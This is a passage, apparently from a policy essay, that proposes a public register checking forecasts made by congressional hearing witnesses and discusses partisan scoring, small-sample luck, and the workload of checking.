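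Partisan scoring is also a danger. The majority party runs a committee, and its staff could choose a generous criterion for friendly witnesses and a harsh one for the others. Agreeing on the criterion before the outcome is known removes much of that freedom, particularly if staff from both parties have to sign it. Some disputes would remain, since even a careful criterion may not cover an outcome that nobody imagined. CBO's nonpartisan status hasn't stopped politicians from attacking its estimates, but anyone can repeat the calculation from its published figures.

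Small samples are harder to fix. If ten witnesses each answer three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all three right (1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), and a newspaper would probably describe that person as a skilled forecaster. A register should therefore publish verdicts on statements and not rank witnesses. Individual scores would begin to be informative only for people who testify often.

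Routine checking looks like a modest amount of work. The nine main hearings had 33 witness appearances. If each appearance produced two scoreable forecasts and each forecast took four hours to check, one person could check them all in less than seven weeks. Some claims would need evidence that doesn't exist yet, and producing it can cost far more than reading reports, as the laboratory trial with novices did. A support agency could leave those claims without a verdict until somebody else paid for the research, and Congress could use a list of them to decide which studies to fund.
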